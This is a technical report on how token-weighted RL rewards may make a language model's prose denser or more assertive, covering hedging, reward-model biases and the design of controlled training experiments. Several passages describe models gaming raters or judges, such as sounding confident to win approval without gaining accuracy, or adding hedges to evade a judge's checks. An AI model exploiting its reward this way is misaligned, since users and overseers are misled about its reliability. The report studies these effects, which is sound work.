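Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, f is 1 if the format is right, and |y| is the number of tokens. The team tried penalties λ of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token, each with KL coefficients of 0 and 0.04. They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs of 500 steps each.

The training used GRPO with Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, so length bias from averaging can't explain the results. It also omitted dividing advantages by the standard deviation, a step that would have magnified tiny differences in length.

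These are the results without the KL penalty:

| Shorter version | Longer version | In training? | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | Yes | Over 98% short |
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | Yes | Over 98% short |
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | Yes | Near-total preference for short |
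| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | No, but similar | Shifted to short |
| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | No, but similar | Shifted to short |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | No | Shifted to short |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No | No shift |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No | No shift |
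| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | No | Already nearly always short |

Training also included a control pair of equal length, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up". Even the smallest penalty produced the figures above 98%, whereas people use both versions, depending on context. The tendency to drop "that" spread to similar constructions outside the training data, but only one of the four less similar constructions shifted.

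With the KL penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually, and none of the distant constructions shifted. Clark and colleagues derive the expected size of the effect:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the KL coefficient. If the starting model uses both versions equally often and the short one saves one token, the formula predicts that the trained model will use the short version 56%, 68% and 92% of the time under the three penalties. These percentages were calculated for this report and assume that training reaches its optimum. Without a KL penalty, there is no such optimum, and only the length of training limits the shift.

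With neither penalty, the share of short versions ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. Both versions earned the same reward, so the model settled on one by chance. A designer who trains one weighted and one unweighted model without a KL penalty could therefore see a large difference in how often they use such a construction, even if the weights didn't cause it.

The experiment penalized length, and the penalty was the same for a content word and a function word with the same number of tokens. But the correctness check required the model to include every phrase from the event, so optional function words were the easiest to drop. For example, changing "gave a gift to his wife" to "gave his wife a gift" raises the density of content words from three in six words to three in five.

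The check also required the articles inside certain phrases, such as "the" in "the cat", so the experiment couldn't show whether a length penalty would lead to fully telegraphic prose. A checker that tested only for the right facts would let the model drop those articles.

### Bonuses for core tokens

Some methods combine token weights with pressure on length. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, try to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They reward "core" tokens and penalise "redundant" ones, which sounds close to a reward for content words. But they choose the tokens by how confident the model was, using

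$$z_t = \frac{\log p_t - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the log-probabilities in the same answer. The method picks the stretches of text with the highest total z and labels every token in them as core. In right answers, it then changes the advantage to

$$A'_t = \begin{cases} A + b\,\alpha\,z_t & \text{for core tokens} \\[4pt] A - b\,\lambda\,\dfrac{\max(0,\;T-L)}{T} & \text{for redundant tokens} \end{cases}$$

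T is the answer's length, L is a limit that tightens during training, and b, α and λ set the strength of the changes. If an answer has 2,000 tokens and the limit is 1,500, the fraction is 0.25 for every redundant token, while core tokens receive no length penalty.

This does not depend on word class. In one example, "Wait" had a z of +0.47 early in the reasoning, where it introduced a useful correction, and −4.13 much later, where it reopened a settled question. Function words are often easy to predict, so many of them may count as core. CreditFilter, which weights tokens by uncertainty, does roughly the opposite, yet gains in maths have been reported for both methods.

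The bonus cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response from 6,252 tokens to 2,313 and raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 61.9% to 68.3%. It cut a 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses by a similar proportion but lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 36.3%.

A second version of the method changes the KL penalty instead of the advantage. It removes the penalty from redundant tokens in overlong answers and adds a term that discourages those tokens. This cut the larger model's responses by 76%, to 1,476 tokens, with an accuracy of 62.7%.

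Neither result shows that the prose became denser, because Zeng and colleagues don't report word classes. But dropping function words can't account for a 76% cut on its own, since removing every one of them would shorten ordinary text by only about half. The model must have left out other material too, probably whole detours and repeated checks. Cutting these could make responses far shorter with little change in density.

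### Language drift under verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards can also make reasoning harder to follow without any explicit pressure on length. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

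A reward for right answers alone provably puts no upper limit on this drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that preserves the answer. Supervised fine-tuning does limit the drift, because the model has to keep matching its example texts. These theorems describe how much drift is possible, not how much a typical run produces.

By another theorem, any cap on drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach. As Sullivan and Koller note, the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. The definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and a model that always gives the right answer differs from people, who sometimes get it wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't show that good reasoning requires strange prose.

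They then trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on school maths problems, with five seeds each for verifiable rewards and for supervised fine-tuning. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they showed parts of it to three other language models, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. The table gives the difference in legibility, which is negative when the reasoning was harder to follow after training with verifiable rewards:

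| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version from each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Versions with similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, while Llama and Gemma could solve very few. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to learn new behaviour instead of using what it already knows. That fits the results, but with three models and one dataset, some other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain them.

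For Llama and Gemma, models trained from different seeds with verifiable rewards were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained on examples were. Separate runs had apparently changed the models' reasoning in different ways.

This kind of drift can occur without a change in density. In one example, the trained Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, an error of reference that counting word classes would not reveal. Length may also affect the legibility scores. The readers saw fixed fractions of each piece of reasoning, so they saw fewer words when the reasoning was short. Comparing pieces of similar length would show how much of the difference in scores remains.

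## Check whether claims become more assertive

The medical reader also complained that the new model had become more assertive, meaning that its wording conveyed more confidence. Assertiveness is separate from accuracy and from the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from the probabilities the model gives its own tokens. For example, a model could write "The capital of Australia is Sydney", which is assertive and wrong, after giving "Sydney" a probability of only 40%.

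In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 model assess political statements. They found only a weak correlation between how assertive its explanations sounded to people and how certain it was internally.

A designer should count hedges separately in right and wrong answers. Less hedging may be an improvement if it occurs only where the weighted model is now right more often, but readers have good reason to object if the model also hedges less in its wrong answers.

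### Counts, ratings and classifiers

The easiest measure is to count hedges and strengtheners (expressions of certainty such as "definitely" or "I'm sure"). The result depends on the word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of dependable hedges, such as "seem", "might" and "probably". It also ignores any match that follows a negation within three words, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a sign of certainty. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also counts "wait" and "hmm", which makes more sense for mathematical reasoning than for medical advice.

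Strengtheners are harder to count than hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports less consistent results for them and suggests that its word list may be the cause, because words like "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses. Fixed lists also miss unusual hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead uses a language model to pick out the hedges in each sentence, with examples such as "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind".

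Measuring hedges per 100 words is misleading when the density of the text also changes. Suppose a 100-word answer contains four hedges, and a telegraphic version drops 20 function words but keeps all four. The rate rises from 4 to 5 per 100 words, although the claims are just as cautious. Counting hedges per clause or per claim avoids this problem.

People can also rate assertiveness directly. Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 coders score 800 texts, and each coder's scores correlated with the average at about 0.7. They used these ratings to build an automatic measure with less than half the squared error of earlier ones.

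Counting only strengtheners such as "definitely" would miss the change that the medical reader noticed, because readers treat an unmarked statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies that opened with a strengthener nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" just as often. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Removing "may" from a sentence is therefore enough to make it sound certain.

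### How raters and reward models treat hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested an early open reward model. Its average score was 4.03 for plain replies, 0.82 for replies with strengtheners and −1.86 for replies with hedges. Plain replies scored higher than those with strengtheners, which suggests that the model was not simply rewarding certainty.

The human judgements behind that reward model show the same pattern much more weakly. Raters mildly disliked hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of the texts they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They showed no particular preference for certainty, as strengtheners were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%).

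The reward model seems to have exaggerated this dislike of hedging. If reward differences are log-odds, as is usually assumed, a gap of 5.89 points gives a plain reply odds of about 360 to 1 over a hedged one. The comparison is rough because the test replies contained little besides the marker, while the rated texts were longer.

Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers and measured how much less often five reward models scored them above wrong ones. The rate fell by 9.4 percentage points for the model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer ones. The older model's accuracy was already low without the hedge, so it had less room to fall. The prefix also expresses much more doubt than a single "may", which might have a much smaller effect.

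Language models that act as judges mostly score hedged writing lower. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, adding hedges to confidently written papers lowered the scores from all three models tested. Adding strengtheners to hedged papers lowered the scores further. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), most of the five judges marked hedged answers down, but GPT-4-turbo tended to accept them as correct.

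A reward model can penalise hedges without rewarding precision. For example, "Many factors affect recovery" contains no hedge but gives a patient almost no information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges favour vague answers more than people do.

Human ratings of quality also rise with assertiveness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Separate groups of people then rated the quality and assertiveness of 1,500 answers from 1 to 5. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertive wording raised the quality scores, since better answers may sound more assured.

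Another of their results makes it more plausible that wording affects raters' judgments. Paid raters missed some factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. A model could therefore gain approval by sounding sure, without becoming more accurate.

### Measurements by stage of training

Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than strengtheners, and the one trained with a reward model did the opposite. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was also trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differed in other ways.

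Recent studies comparing training stages have focused on models' internal confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors, with the number for Qwen3-8B rising from 50 to 1,768. In a Llama 3.1 series with a checkpoint after each stage, supervised fine-tuning reduced the model's uncertainty, and preference training then widened its top choice's lead over the alternatives.

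Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained one Qwen model in three ways on the same data. For open-ended questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

None of this measures wording. A model can assign 99% probability to every word of "It may be Canberra", and the first study would count that answer as highly confident even though it hedges.

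There is much less evidence on wording. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* reports that the number of uncertainty expressions varied far more from response to response after GRPO than in the baseline. No published study seems to have counted hedges after each training stage of a recent text-only model.

### When the judge favours hedging

Preference training can also make a model hedge more. The clearest case comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there.

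They first edited 96 answers so that, for example, "there is" became "there appears to be". Three recent judges (from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average, although the claims about the image hadn't changed. The edits also added a stock opening and a filler sentence, so this test can't isolate the effect of the hedges.

The training data gives better evidence. Liang and colleagues examined a public set of answers that GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, or 1.48 times as many. The team then trained the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on these preferences with DPO and counted hedges on three benchmarks:

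| Benchmark | Hedges before DPO | Hedges after DPO | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

On AMBER, "appears to" and its variants rose from 649 occurrences to 1,252. These are raw counts, so longer answers could account for part of the increase. Length can't explain why the preferred answers contain more hedges, though, because the team matched those pairs for length.

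Liang and colleagues also relabelled preference pairs with a score for how well each answer's content matched the image. The preferred and rejected answers then contained almost the same number of hedges (3,032 and 2,977). The candidate answers came from the same pool, so the preference for hedging came from GPT-4V's ratings.

A likely reason is that these judges look for false claims about an image, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false than "there is a dog". *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write image captions, includes a penalty to stop the model from exploiting this. It multiplies the reward by

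$$\exp\big(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here n is the number of hedges, and the model can use one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. A 270-word caption with eight hedges is five over that limit and keeps about 61% of its reward.

The training data can also affect how much a reward model favors hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), one reward model learned from pairs in which the chosen answers happened to contain more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. It is therefore worth scoring the same answers with and without hedges before training a policy, to see which version the reward model or judge prefers.

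### Hedges by word class

Hedges belong to several word classes, so token weights don't treat them alike. The table shows the weights under two rules:

| Word class | Examples | Nouns and lexical verbs doubled | All content words doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modals | "may", "might", "could" | 1 | 1 |
| Lexical verbs | "suggest", "appear", "seem", "think" | 2 | 2 |
| Nouns | "possibility", "chance" | 2 | 2 |
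| Adverbs | "perhaps", "possibly", "probably" | 1 | 2 |
| Adjectives | "possible", "likely", "unclear" | 1 | 2 |

Published hedge lists don't always follow these classes. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), for example, groups "seems to" and "appears to" with "might" and "may". A designer who wants to know how the weights affected hedging needs to re-sort the hedges with a tagger.

The mix of hedges can also change without any token weights. Regrouping the counts that Liang and colleagues published for GPT-4V's preferences gives this:

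| Hedges | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest", "appear", "indicate" | 1,297 | 783 | 1.66 |
| "Could be", "might be", "may be" | 568 | 463 | 1.23 |
| "Likely", "possibly" | 501 | 361 | 1.39 |
| Others | 298 | 187 | 1.59 |

GPT-4V's ratings favoured hedging with lexical verbs more than hedging with modals. After ordinary DPO, the share of LLaVA's hedges that were forms of "appear", "seem", "suggest" or "indicate" rose from 58% to 63% across the three benchmarks.

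### "May cause" or "causes"

After "The drug", a model could write "causes drowsiness" or "may cause drowsiness". The choice is between a lexical verb and a function word, so the push towards "causes" is p(1 − p)(w_c A_c − w_f A_f), as before. If both words lead to equally good answers, doubling the weight on verbs favours "causes" when the answers score well and "may" when they score badly.

Extra weight on verbs can even make a model more cautious. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "causes" or "may", but the claim with "causes" is false and a checker notices. Answers with "causes" then have an average advantage of −0.2, and answers with "may" have +0.2. With uniform weights, the push towards "causes" is −0.10. Doubling the weight on "causes" changes the push to −0.15, so the model learns more quickly to hedge.

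The model could also write "appears to cause drowsiness", which hedges with a lexical verb. With three options, the push on each word is its probability times the gap between its own weighted advantage and the average weighted advantage. The table assumes that each word starts with a probability of one third:

| Average advantage | Weights | "may" | "appears" | "causes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 with any of the words | Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
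| | Verbs doubled | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| +0.1 with a hedge, −0.2 without | Uniform | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| | Verbs doubled | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| −0.1 with a hedge, +0.2 without | Uniform | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| | Verbs doubled | −0.04 | −0.08 | +0.12 |

In the first case, the score does not depend on hedging. The weights make "may" less likely, while "appears" and "causes" become more likely by equal amounts. Once "may" has almost disappeared, the two remaining words have the same weight, so the probabilities stop shifting. The share of hedged sentences would fall from two in three to one in two, and all the remaining hedges would use "appears".

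This leads to the testable prediction that extra weight on nouns and verbs should shift hedging from modals such as "may" to lexical verbs such as "appears" before it removes hedging. Removing the remaining hedges would require a score that favours unhedged claims. The prediction holds only where hedged answers tend to score above average. In the third case they score below average, so doubling the weight on verbs suppresses "appears" faster than "may".

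No published study seems to have tested whether token-weighted rewards make claims more assertive. A test would need hedge counts by word class from a weighted and an unweighted model, and the average advantage of hedged answers during training. It should also cover whole sentences, because a hedge can come before the claim. In "Trials suggest that the drug causes drowsiness", for example, "suggest" hedges the claim before "causes" appears.

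Other reward designs have different effects. If the rule doubles the weight of all content words, training on good answers makes "Perhaps the drug" more likely relative to "The drug" at the start of a sentence, because "perhaps" has twice the weight of "the". If the reward includes a bonus for each noun and lexical verb, "may cause" gets the same bonus as "causes", but "appears to cause" gets a larger one because it has an extra verb, so the model could learn to hedge more.

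### Dense prose can be cautious

Hedges and nouns sit at opposite ends of Biber's first dimension, so it would be easy to conclude that a model with more nouns must be hedging less. But Biber's general hedges are mostly conversational expressions such as "sort of", "kind of" and "maybe". Academic writers hedge too, often with lexical verbs and adjectives. Compare two cautious ways to warn a patient:

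> I think it could maybe hurt your liver.
>
> Available evidence suggests a possible association with liver damage.

The first has a lexical density of 50% and three hedges ("think", "could" and "maybe"). The second has a density of 78% and two hedges ("suggests" and "possible"), and "association" does not imply that the drug causes the damage.

A model that moved from the first style to the second would score as more informational on Biber's scale while remaining cautious. A hedge counter built for one kind of text could miss that caution, since *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the domain. For example, a list made for conversation might include "maybe" but not "suggests", so the hedge count could fall even though the model was still cautious.

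Human raters can make a similar mistake. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in simple language tended to be rated less assertive, and that simplicity and assertiveness were hard to separate. A reader may therefore think a dense answer is more certain than the earlier version, even when it keeps every hedge. If ratings of assertiveness rise but hedges per claim don't fall, raters may be reacting to density.

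## Compare a weighted model with an unweighted one and correct the drift

Counts of word classes and hedges can show that two models write differently, but not why. To find out whether token weights cause the difference, a designer has to train several models that differ only in those weights, and can take most of the method from related experiments.

### Six versions of one training run

Experimenters call each version of a training run an arm. Six arms would cover the main possibilities:

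| Arm | Weights before rescaling | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 on every token | The effect of ordinary training |
| Content words | 2 on content words, 1 elsewhere | The main question |
| Nouns only | 2 on nouns | Whether nouns drive the effect |
| Verbs only | 2 on lexical verbs | Whether verbs drive it, or pull the other way |
| Function words only | 2 on function words | Whether the shift reverses |
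| Shuffled | The content-word arm's weights, in random order | Whether unequal weights change style wherever they fall |

All six runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, number of sampled answers, reward, optimiser settings and number of steps. Hu and colleagues controlled their comparison of DATC with GRPO this way, so the two runs differed only in how they divided the advantage among tokens.

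Total weight has to match too, so each answer's weights should be rescaled to average 1. If a quarter of the tokens are nouns, the nouns-only arm gives each noun a weight of 1.6 and every other token 0.8. In DPO, a scheme such as GAW-PO, which only ever lowers the weights on rejected answers, also weakens the total push against those answers, so its control should give every rejected token the same reduced weight.

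The shuffled arm is useful because a weighted update has two parts. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them, here in simplified notation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t\,g_t \;=\; \bar w\,\bar g \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w_t-\bar w)(g_t-\bar g)$$

Here g is the gradient from one token, T is the number of tokens, and bars mark averages over the answer. The first part is the uniform update multiplied by the average weight. The second part depends on which tokens got which weights, and random shuffling makes it zero on average. A single shuffle leaves some noise, so the software should reshuffle for every answer.

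A fixed dataset may need several runs with shuffled weights. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), which weights whole responses rather than tokens, randomly reassigned the weights ten times in each of four settings. The real weights improved the model's preference for the better response more than any of the 40 reassignments did.

If an arm drops tokens altogether, the number used to divide the loss also matters. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) includes a control that trains on a random 20% of tokens. Dividing such a loss by the number of tokens kept, rather than by the total number, makes each kept token count five times as much.

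It also helps to test the counts on a shift of known size. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) mixed correct medical answers with subtly harmful ones in proportions from 0% to 100%, fine-tuned a model on each mixture, and checked that the measurements detected the change. Kaplan compared these models with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice, which removed the effect of fine-tuning itself. For register, a designer could fine-tune on answers with 0%, 5% or 10% of their articles ("a", "an" and "the") deleted. If the counts can't detect the 5% version, they won't detect a similar shift from token weights.

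### Equal steps, equal reward and equal length

Arms that train for the same number of steps may not learn equally fast. Suppose these are the lexical densities and accuracies of two arms (the numbers are invented):

| | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: density | 46.0% | 47.0% |
| Uniform: accuracy | 62% | 70% |
| Content words: density | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Content words: accuracy | 70% | 74% |

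At step 500, the weighted model was 1.2 points denser than the uniform model. But the weighted model had already reached 70% accuracy at step 300, when it was only 0.2 points denser than the uniform model at the same accuracy. Most of the gap could therefore come from the weighted model learning faster, in which case the uniform model would also have become denser with more training.

A designer who saves checkpoints throughout training can compare the weighted and unweighted models at matched reward, at matched KL distance from the starting model, and on answers of similar length. These are separate comparisons because one pair of checkpoints will rarely match on all three.

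The comparison at equal training steps should still come first, because it gives the total effect of the weighting. Matching the models on reward, KL distance or length hides any part of the effect that comes through those quantities.

### Prompts and outcomes

The test prompts should cover the registers in which people will use the model. For a medical assistant, these might be replies to patients, clinical summaries, instructions, news items and casual conversation. The prompts can describe a situation without supplying a sample text, as Nieth and colleagues' prompts did. When the team varied the order, tone and formality of its conversation prompts, the models' distances from human writing changed but their ranking didn't.

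Both models answer each prompt, and the analysis uses the difference between their answers. This removes much of the variation that comes from some prompts being easy and others hard, or some chatty and others technical. The designer should also calculate rates for each answer before averaging, because one repetitive answer can distort a pooled rate. Reinhart and colleagues found that a small Llama base model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text.

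If the model can reason before answering, the test should be run with reasoning on and off. One of Kaplan's models, trained on 75% harmful advice, gave self-interested answers about as often as the reference model when it reasoned first. With reasoning off, it was 30 percentage points less likely to give the aligned answer. Nobody knows whether reasoning also hides changes in register, but checking takes little extra work.

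Seven outcomes would cover the complaints about density and assertiveness: lexical density; the rates of nouns, lexical verbs, articles and prepositions; and hedges per claim, with modals and lexical verbs counted separately. The designer should fix this list before looking at any results, because picking the largest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate it. In Kaplan, a preliminary run over seven traits found a drop of about 18 points in one of them, but a retest of that trait with new questions found a drop of 12 points. Other measurements can still be useful if the designer labels them as exploratory.

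People should rate a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. One group can rate how easy each answer is to follow and another how certain the writer sounds, since dense prose can make a claim sound more certain than it is. Raters should see the answers in random order and in pairs of similar length, so that order and length don't bias the ratings. The analysis has to account for each rater scoring many answers.

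### How many prompts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the number of independent prompts needed to detect an average difference δ between two models:

$$n = V\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

The two z values set the false-alarm rate and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The variance ω² measures how much the true shift differs from prompt to prompt. The σ² terms measure the randomness of each model's answers, and K is the number of answers per prompt.

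With one answer per prompt, V is the variance of the paired differences. If their standard deviation is 4 points of lexical density and the designer wants to detect a shift of 0.5 points, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 0.5², or about 500 prompts.

Testing many features at once needs more. With 66 features, each at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Reinhart and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 66 tests, this raises the first z value to about 3.37:

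| Smallest shift to detect | One outcome | Seven outcomes | 66 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 130 | 200 | 280 |
| 0.5 points | 500 | 800 | 1,130 |
| 0.25 points | 2,010 | 3,190 | 4,540 |

These figures apply to each register the designer wants to assess separately. They also assume that the prompts are independent, so six rewordings of one question don't count as six prompts. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired answers, related prompts and corrections for multiple tests. When its developers applied it to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

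Sampling several answers per prompt reduces only the variance that comes from the models' randomness. Suppose the variance of 16 consists of 4 for real differences between prompts and 6 for the randomness of each model. With four answers per prompt, the variance falls to 7 and the designer needs about 220 prompts, but each model must generate 880 answers instead of 500. New prompts are better unless they are hard to write.

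Lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the noise is risky because it can change what the model writes. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, lowering the temperature triples the smallest variance the test can reach.

An estimate from a pilot should replace the assumed 4 points. Comparing two sets of answers from the same uniform model shows how much of the variation comes from sampling. It also tests the method, because the true difference is zero. Kaplan ran this check on 40 models, and the 95% interval for self-interest wrongly excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance.

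If the experiment finds no shift, the designer should report how large a shift it could have missed. With 500 prompts and a measured difference of 0.1 points, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any difference in density between these two trained models is probably smaller than 0.4 points.

### More prompts can't replace more training runs

A test on 500 prompts measures two particular models precisely. It doesn't show whether a second training run with the same token weights would give the same result, because each run also depends on a random seed, which controls things like the order of the data.

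In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. This variation was about twice as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and larger than any effect they had been trying to explain. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

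Style may vary less than accuracy, since all three Greek models reasoned in Greek, whatever their accuracy. But Clark and colleagues saw the use of some short constructions range from 0% to 100% between seeds, so a designer can't assume that density will be stable.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use this formula for the number of runs per arm:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

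Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. Suppose average density has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds. Two identical arms with one run each would then have a more than one-in-three chance of differing by at least 0.5 points. Detecting a real shift of 0.5 points with 80% power would take about ten runs per arm, and detecting a shift of one point would take about three. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when there are so few.

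Ten runs of each of the six arms would cost too much for most teams. A cheaper plan is to train the uniform arm three times first, to get a rough estimate of the variation between runs. Most of the remaining runs should go to the uniform and content-word arms, with fewer for the rest. In the analysis, each run contributes one average per outcome, so that thousands of prompts don't make the sample look larger than the few runs it contains.

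### What different results would mean

Except where the table says otherwise, these are changes relative to the uniform arm:

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Density and nouns up, articles and prepositions down | Telegraphic style |
| Nouns and prepositions up, verbs down, articles steady or up | Nominal style, even if density hasn't changed |
| Every arm, including the uniform one, shifts alike from the starting model | Ordinary training |
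| The shuffled arm shifts as much as the content-word arm | Unequal weights in general, wherever they fall |
| The content-word and function-word arms shift in opposite directions | The choice of words to weight matters |
| The nouns-only and verbs-only arms shift in opposite directions and the content-word arm barely moves | Two effects that cancel out |
| The difference disappears at equal reward | Faster learning |
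| The difference disappears at equal length | A change in length |
| Fewer modal hedges, more lexical-verb hedges | Hedging in a different form |
| Fewer hedges of both kinds, in wrong answers as well as right ones | More assertive claims |
| Raters hear more certainty, but hedges per claim are unchanged | Raters may be reacting to density |
| Runs within an arm differ as much as the arms do | No conclusion without more runs |

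Several of these can be true at once. For example, ordinary training could make all arms more nominal while the content-word arm also starts to drop articles.

The formula for a single choice point predicts the opposite shifts in the fifth row, because its bias depends on the difference between the two weights. If extra weight on content words and extra weight on function words both made prose denser, the cause would have to be something other than that bias.

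### Change the weights

No published study seems to have tested a remedy for a register shift caused by token weights. The remedies below are predictions from the update formula or ideas from related work, and each would need its own arm in the experiment. Putting an example of the desired register in the prompt is worth trying before any retraining. In tests by Nieth and colleagues, examples usually brought models only slightly closer to human writing, but they helped one small Llama model a great deal with stories and news.

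One remedy is to equalise the average weight of each word class. If a weight audit shows that nouns average 1.2 and function words 0.8 in high-scoring answers, the software divides every noun's weight in those answers by 1.2 and every function word's by 0.8. A noun weighted 1.8 and a function word weighted 1.2 then both get a weight of 1.5. Low-scoring answers need their own divisors. This method requires running a tagger during training or repeating the audit from time to time.

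Rescaling the weights so that each token class averages 1 preserves differences within a class, so it suits schemes based on uncertainty or reward-model gradients. It would cancel a rule that only doubles the weights of nouns and verbs, because every weight would return to 1. Equal averages don't guarantee equal weights at each choice point, so some bias could remain.

A more thorough remedy gives each position a single weight, whichever word the model picks there. A designer who wants to concentrate training on content words could use the average weight of all the words that might come next:

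$$w_t = \sum_v \pi_t(v)\,w(v)$$

If "blood" and "your" each have a 50% probability after "Check", and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, both get the average weight of 1. After "Check your", a content word is almost certain, so the weight is close to 1.5. Training still gives more weight to positions where content words are likely, but it no longer favours "blood" over an equally good "your".

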